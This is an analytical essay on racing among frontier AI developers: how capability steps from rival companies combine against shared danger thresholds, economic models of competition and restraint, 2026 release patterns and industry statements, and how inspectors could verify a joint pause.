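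Some dangers may depend on how much AI people use in total, whoever supplies it. For example, large numbers of agents from different companies could disrupt a financial market that could absorb the agents of any one company. Suppose five companies supply 20 units of use each, and the danger threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units in total. The chance of crossing it is 10% if one company adds 10 units, and 50% if all five do. To keep the chance at 10% when all five expand, each company could add only two units.

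Steps then add up directly, and a company with an old model and many customers can use up more of the margin than the company with the strongest model. However well a company tests its own systems, it cannot measure the margin without knowing how much its competitors are adding.

### How often do developers overtake each other?

Developers often overtake one another. Epoch AI combines more than fifty tests of language models into one capability index. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A fourfold step takes roughly six months at fifteenfold annual growth, so the lead changes three or four times while one developer completes such a step.

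The count somewhat overstates the rivalry between companies because it includes changes from one OpenAI model to another, such as o1 replacing o1-mini and GPT-5 replacing o3-pro. The website Globaia, using the same index, counts 12 changes between companies since March 2023. That is still about one every three months since GPT-4 lost the lead, or about two during a fourfold step.

Most of these changes were small. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the jumps between leaders have become faster but smaller. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024, or less than two points every seven weeks. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, seven weeks of growth is about half a doubling. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, while the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro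 ran from 158 to 170. Companies this close can't reliably tell which of them is at the frontier, so a rule that applies only to the leader would be hard to enforce.

Small steps are reassuring only if results arrive between them. Otherwise, several small steps give the industry no more warning than one large step. If a breach stays hidden for four months, as some of Anthropic's may have, the frontier grows about 2.5-fold (1.3 doublings) in that time at the same rate of growth, and a different developer takes the lead two or three times.

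Developers also release models close together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic on 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon from Google on 10 November and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI on 17 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's new model moved past Google's on another index, by the research firm Artificial Analysis. Google can hardly have waited to learn from experience with Claude Fable 5.2, which came out one day before its own model. Release dates don't show when training or internal testing took place, though, and companies may have known more about each other's models than the public did.

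OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released 44 models between January and 18 November, nearly one a week, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. It also reports four releases from OpenAI in September. At that pace, a rule that made everyone wait for results on every new model would stop development almost permanently. Many of the models were smaller or cheaper versions of existing ones, so a rule limited to models that might advance the frontier would require far fewer waits.

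The evidence on timing fits leapfrogging with small, overlapping steps, but it can't show whether the companies share a threshold. Models with similar scores have similar abilities, but they may not have similar goals or equally good safeguards. For misuse, a single ability threshold may be a fair description, since a given level of skill is likely to help an attacker whichever company supplies it. But whether the attacker can get that help depends on each company's safeguards, so each company still poses a separate risk. For loss of control, differences in training could matter even more.

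### What shared test results would restore

Sharing results matters most when there is one threshold and a warning band. Suppose the band is one doubling wide and two companies take turns making fourfold steps, one landing on the even levels and the other on the odd.

If the two companies keep their results secret, one of them always crosses the threshold. Suppose they are at levels 8 and 7 and the threshold is at 8.5. The company at 8 sees the warning and stops, but the company at 7 is too far away to see it and steps to 9. If the threshold is instead at 9.5, the company at 7 steps to 9, sees the warning and stops, but the company at 8 steps to 10 and crosses. If each publishes its results and waits for the other's before moving, neither ever crosses, because between them they test every doubling. A single company taking fourfold steps would cross half the time, so two developers are more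 dangerous than one if they keep their results secret and safer if they share them. This result depends on perfect tests and a warning band.

Sharing results can also reduce the damage from steps that miss their target, but only if the developers take turns. In the earlier table, five developers aiming for level 10 at once had a 10.9% chance of crossing a threshold at 11. If they instead go one at a time and all stop at the first warning, with a one-doubling warning band that begins at level 10, the chance falls to 4.4%, because a warning often stops the remaining developers before they step. If all five have already started, shared results come too late to undo the largest error.

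Measuring each step from a different level would be enough to prevent leapfrogging. A rule could let each company advance fourfold beyond the highest level at which anyone has published clean test results, instead of beyond the newest model. All three companies in the example would then stop at level 10 until results arrived. A follower could still go straight to levels the leader had tested. But the rule assumes that the threshold is the same for all companies and that outsiders can trust the results, and a company with weak tests could declare a level safe for everyone.

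If each company has a separate threshold, sharing results restores much less of the margin. Five independent risks of 2% still give a 9.6% chance of at least one failure, even after every company has read the others' results. A failure at one company can alert the others to a common cause, if people contain the failure in time. To limit the remaining risk, the companies would need to share their risk estimates and agree on a total allowance, so that each knew how much of it was left.

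Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every company publishes its findings about capabilities at once. All companies then share one frontier, and their separate thresholds become one. Gan notes that real publications would fall short of this because they come with a delay, companies keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read them too. Publishing methods also differs from publishing test results. A company that learns how its competitor reached level 10 can aim for 12 sooner, but learning only how the competitor's model behaved warns it without helping it much to build the next one.

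Either way, companies would need a common scale to know whether another company's result applies to their own next step. According to the Arabic news site Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal training curves in November and called on AI companies to adopt a common measure of statistical loss, a model's error in predicting data, for setting a safe pace. Companies could use such a measure to tell how far apart two models are if they calculate it on the same data. They would still have to exchange safety test results, because loss doesn't measure whether a model is dangerous. Neither would help with dangers that depend on total use, for which companies would have to exchange figures on how widely people use their systems.

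## Does competition make developers take larger steps?

When several developers step at once, they can use up more of the margin than any of them intended. Competition may also lead each developer to choose larger steps, because a developer that advances keeps the profits while everyone bears the danger. In most economic models of this problem, rivals go further than they would if they decided together. How much further depends largely on what a lead is worth and how long it lasts.

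### A private gain and a shared loss

Diekert's planner, who advances at most once, decides alone. In the full game, N players share the resource and can't make binding agreements. Each player already uses an equal share of the safe level x and can add a step of its own. In the period when a player takes its step, it keeps all of the extra use. If the resource survives, the players then divide the higher safe level equally. A player whose own step is sᵢ can expect a payoff of

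u(x/N + sᵢ) + [β / (1 − β)] × [S(x + s) / S(x)] × u((x + s)/N)

where s is the sum of everybody's steps. The first term is the immediate gain, which the player doesn't have to share. The second is the future, which every player's step puts at risk for all of them.

The next table applies Diekert's worked example to a threshold between 0 and 10 doublings, with the players starting at level 2. The example uses a uniform prior, a square-root benefit and a discount factor of 0.8.

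| Players | Total step from level 2 | Chance of crossing | Level from which nobody advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 doublings | 25% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 33% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 58% | 5.3 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 100% | 6.4 |

A group of any size that decided jointly would go as far as the single player in the table. Five players acting separately therefore go more than twice as far as is best for them, and ten are certain to destroy the resource.

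Diekert calls the outcome with two or five players the cautious equilibrium. The players take one step, which is too large, and then stay where they are if the resource survives. Staying is then also the best joint decision, so the only mistake was the size of the step. There is always an aggressive equilibrium too, in which everyone takes as much as possible at once. A player who expects the others to do this expects the resource to collapse regardless of its own choice, and so may as well take its share.

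If the players already have enough to lose, the threat of collapse can lead them to the best outcome without any agreement. With five players, this happens at level 5.3 and above, where neither the group nor any single player gains by advancing. Between levels 3.8 and 5.3, the group does best by staying where it is, but each player still gains by going a little further.

These figures exaggerate the effect of competition. Diekert chose the low discount factor to make the effect visible, and admits it is unrealistic. In this game, a player has its gain to itself for one period. Recent leaders of Epoch AI's capability index have stayed on top for a median of roughly seven weeks. If a period is that long and players discount the future by 5% a year, five players together step only about 5% further than one would. So if rivals catch up within weeks, the shared loss alone gives developers little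 reason to take larger steps.

The players' steps also add up in this game, which suits dangers that depend on total use. If the danger depends only on the most capable system, rivals instead have to decide how far to push the frontier.

### Expecting the worst of others

Even when a game has a cautious equilibrium, people may not play it. In *Collective Risk-Taking in the Commons*, Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2019) study a game in which several people claim parts of a resource that has two possible sizes. Their claims fit even the smaller size if everyone is cautious, but only the larger one if everyone is bold.

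Suppose two players each claim part of a sum that is equally likely to be 10 or 14, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than the sum. If each claims 5, each is certain to get 5. If each claims 7, each gets 3.5 on average. But a player who expects the other to claim 7 can be sure of only 3, so a player who cares about the average will also claim 7, even though both would do better if each claimed 5.

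The laboratory results differ between versions of this research. The earliest, *Collective Dangerous Behavior* (Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2013), reported that participants mostly played the dangerous equilibria, largely because they were pessimistic about what others would claim. A later working paper, *Collective Risk-Taking with Threshold Effects* (Lucchetti et al., 2015), found that individuals mostly played cautiously, but some groups still ended up in a dangerous equilibrium even though every member disliked risk.

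So the experiments show only that people sometimes fail to coordinate on caution when it would suit all of them, not that they generally fail. Diekert also points out that the 2013 paper doesn't make clear whether participants could talk to each other, and being able to talk has made a crucial difference in other threshold experiments. AI developers can talk to each other, but talking doesn't commit them to anything.

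Diekert is more optimistic about rational players. In an example with ten players, caution is the better choice at a wide range of starting levels, even for a player who thinks there is a more than 50% chance that all the others will be aggressive.

### Where two rivals stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study how far two competing firms will push the frontier. They assume that each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and that only the leader's level creates hazard. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the frontier ends up between two bounds. Both bounds come from the earlier stopping rule, under which a developer advances until the proportional gain from more capability equals the hazard.

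The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival stayed at the starting point. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress and may increase it. The last firm still advancing therefore has at least as much reason to go on as a monopolist, so the frontier can't stop before the point where a monopolist would.

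The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop advancing. Such a firm overestimates what it will gain from each advance, because it expects a lead but its rival advances too. At the upper bound, even the gains it expects no longer justify the hazard. If either firm stops there, the other sees this, has nothing to gain by going on alone, and stops too. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, so neither goes further. The argument also works with more than two firms.

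In one of the paper's examples, a firm's prize grows by about a third with each unit of capability, and a lead of one unit raises its share of the prize from 50% to 73%. The hazard starts at 20% per unit and grows by about half with each further unit. If the firms always split the prize equally, they would stop at level 1.0, after a 22% chance of disaster. When they compete for shares, the paper's formulas give a lower bound of 1.9, with a 44% chance of disaster, and an upper bound of 3.5, with a 78% chance. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct for a contest this strong, the firms stop together at the upper bound.

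A greater hazard moves both bounds inward, so in this model danger restrains the race. The opposite can happen if a system stays dangerous after its developer stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms already facing a large state hazard have less of a future to protect, so a uniformly higher hazard makes them race for longer. In that case, the hazard's growth rate restrains them rather than its level.

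### When a rival's restraint is hard to see

The upper bound depends on each firm noticing immediately when the other stops. If there is a delay, the first firm to stop falls behind while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain, though there may also be equilibria in which they stop.

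If news travels faster, both firms eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first, so both keep going for a while. The average overshoot past the upper bound is at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay, so it disappears as detection becomes instant.

In the paper's example, racing for ever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive, whereas two racing firms can expect a disaster after just one period. So when each firm knows that the other is rational, endless racing is possible only if firms are extremely slow to detect a stop.

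Doubt about the rival does much more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever happens, and divide the outcomes by how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With medium trust, rational firms may stop at once or race for ever, and both outcomes are equilibria.
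- With high trust, rational firms can still stop at once, and the chance that two of them race for ever falls quickly as trust rises.

In practice, a rational rival can also behave like the type that never stops. If it sincerely believes the danger threshold is far away, it will keep going after others have stopped.

Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can make matters worse, because it weakens agreements to stop together. Faster detection does make it safer for one firm to stop first and rely on the other to follow, since a rational rival will follow sooner. But when firms have agreed to stop on the same date, each loses very little by racing past that date until it sees that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

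The next table shows this effect in the paper's example when each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being rational.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 periods | Both stop at once, or both race for ever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 periods | Both race for ever |
| Under 0.56 periods | They can stop, but may still race for ever |

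At this level of trust, the paper's upper limit on the chance that both firms race forever is still 30%, even with instant news. If each firm instead thought its rival had a 50% chance of being rational, and news took one period on average, the limit would be about 1.5%. Firms in the example can stop at such low levels of trust only because disaster comes so soon in a race, so the percentages don't carry over to AI. But the mechanism means a little more transparency isn't always an improvement.

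### Is it the danger or the prize?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an earlier and simpler model of an AI race. Each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the value of finishing first leads it to give up too much. As Fudenberg and Koh note, developers in this model can't observe their rivals and respond, so the model can't show whether they would stop if they saw their rivals stop.

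In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm respond by changing its speed, and there is no danger while the frontier stays at or below a safe level that rises over time. Suppose that racing at full speed would increase each firm's profits by 10% a year, and that the safe level rises at half of full speed. If both firms keep to the safe level, each gives up 5 percentage points of profit growth a year, so both do better by holding back if racing carries an average hazard, suitably weighted over time, of more than 5% a year.

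That is not enough to make them hold back, because a firm that races alone takes profit from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for the hazard. Below the lower one, racing is an equilibrium and holding back isn't. Between the two, both are equilibria, and above the higher one, only holding back is. These results are for strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make restraint easier, but even safety progress close to full speed doesn't rule out a race.

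Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much each cause contributes to racing. In its model, three companies each choose a constant share of compute to use for making their AI more capable. A catastrophe would destroy what all three have, and a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. When the companies compete, they go through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

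At the racing pace, one more month of delay would remove 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, so a company must have a strong private reason not to wait. Impatience accounts for 0.25% a month, which triples to 0.75% because each of the three companies counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The prize for winning must account for the remaining 7.5 points or so. Diekert's game gave a similar result when leads were short-lived, because a shared loss made little difference unless the winner gained something lasting.

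But Gan assumes that racing companies put half of their compute into research, and sets the prize incentive strong enough to make them do so, rather than estimating it from data. The share of the difference in catastrophe risk due to the prize also depends on the method. It is over 90% if Gan removes the contest before the shared hazard, and 65% when averaged over both orders of removal. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

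The common rule is also extreme. Under the paper's formula, a 69-month schedule leaves only about 0.06% of compute for capability research, so the companies would nearly stop that research and rely mostly on growth in their computing power for progress. The calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter racing at all. Suppose a developer is sure that its rival will deploy a dangerous system if it doesn't do so itself, and that the chance of disaster is the same either way. The developer then faces the same expected loss from disaster whether or not it deploys, so only the prize affects its choice. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which developers deploy at an expected loss.

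Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about what happens after one developer holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a rival that sees the other stop will also stop once the hazard is high enough, so stopping reduces the danger. In Tan's model, the rival goes ahead regardless. Tan's result is correct for that kind of rival, but the model excludes by assumption the response that makes restraint worthwhile in *Racing to Ruin*. Tan proposes making developers privately liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize.

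### From going further to checking less often

None of these models includes a test between steps, so a race could advance the frontier further and faster without making developers scale further between tests.

The square-root rule suggests that competition would lengthen the distance between tests too. The best step grows with what a developer loses by stopping to test, and shrinks as the harm from overshooting grows. Suppose three developers each count only a third of that harm, because the rest falls on others. Each then takes steps √3, or 1.7, times as long as would be best for all of them together. If competition also doubles what a developer loses in a week of testing, its steps become 2.4 times as long. Measured in doublings of effective compute, a step that would have been a twofold increase becomes more than a fivefold one.

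Lengthening the steps from one doubling to 2.4 could carry developers past a narrow warning band. If the tests are perfect and the band is one doubling wide, the chance of missing it rises from zero to 59%.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when the faster option is riskier. They paired participants, who chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a participant forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

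Choosing Unsafe also raised a participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The risk grew with the proportion of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Participants with a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those with a maximum of 60%, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

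The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. Participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen it. A participant who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players chose Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, so falling behind raised them. This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and isn't significant when the analysis leaves out participants' first choices. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction.

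The experiment moderately supports the idea that risky steps provoke more risky steps. It is weaker evidence about a shared catastrophe, because the setback hit only the participant who took the risk. A company's managers also have more time, information and colleagues than someone playing a short game, though they have far more to lose by falling behind.

### When it pays to let a rival go first

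Competition can also slow developers down. If results are public, a developer that waits can learn from a rival's step without taking the risk itself. According to Diekert, competitive search is slow in Rob's market model because each investor bears the cost of building too much, while everyone learns from it.

Suppose a developer loses four units more by being the first to try a new level than by going second, because the first may face lawsuits or lose customers. Every developer also loses one unit for each month it stays at the old level. A developer is willing to wait as long as there is at least a one-in-four chance each month that somebody else will go first. If all developers behave alike, the first step comes after an average of two months with two developers and 3.2 months with five. A single developer would go at once because it has nobody to wait for.

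Waiting for a rival to go first protects a developer only if crossing the threshold harms the first developer more than the others. If a crossing would kill everyone, letting a rival go first gives no protection. A lead can also be valuable enough to outweigh the risk of going first, in which case nobody waits. The rapid releases of 2026 suggest that this is usually the case. For the gravest dangers, then, public test results can help developers see a warning but are unlikely to make anyone wait.

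In Gan's ideal case, where companies publish their methods fully and immediately, they instead slow to the pace of the common rule. No company can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each company also bears all the hazard its research adds, because that research advances every company's systems.

### What companies said in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he replied "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

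Fudenberg and Koh interpret these remarks as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. That would make the problem one of coordination, which better information and trust could solve. But a company that would cheat could truthfully say the same thing. It might prefer a pause by everyone to a race by everyone, but prefer most of all to advance in secret while the others paused. If the remarks were sincere, they rule out a company that wants to race whatever happens, but they don't show whether a company would slow down with its rivals or cheat.

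Amodei called for a slower pace in September and other leaders backed him, but they had no way to hold one another to it. The cluster of rival releases that November is only weak evidence that the calls had failed, but it is consistent with economic models in which racing remains an equilibrium even when everyone would prefer restraint.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, since each company still gains as much as before by going faster. In Gan's model, if every company used 25% of its compute for safety while racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule.

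A company could also slow down alone and hope that others follow. In Gan's model, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry benefits much less than it would if the same limit applied to everybody. *Racing to Ruin* has a more hopeful result, but its firms stop for good, whereas a real company can end a pause at any time. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat to resume could keep rivals racing past the upper bound, or could persuade them to stop well before it because they know that the race will restart if they don't.

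### What would inspectors have to see?

An agreement lasts only if each side can discover a secret advance in time to respond. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much time two countries that pause together would have. The follower starts six months behind. About 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, so it slows down as it gets closer and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted.

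The 12 months the follower would need to catch up shrink during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months if it broke the agreement. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and eventually monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also do safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement.

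These dates depend on assumed national payoffs and an invented scenario, so they are not forecasts. The more important result is that a pause gets harder to verify as it goes on, unless the countries also limit how many chips they add. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months, so each country has about nine times as much after 18.9 months as at the start. A developer that broke the agreement then could take a much larger step than on the first day.

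Gan takes the practical measures from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a joint pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited facilities. The five-year pause is nearly twice as long as the longest of Gan's three example agreements, so it would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or more shared safety work than Gan assumes in those examples.

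Counting chips would reveal a large training run more easily than a better algorithm. To limit steps in effective compute, not just raw compute, inspectors would also need access to the companies' research and unreleased models. If they saw only released models, they would learn of a step after the developer had taken it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its internal progress, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.
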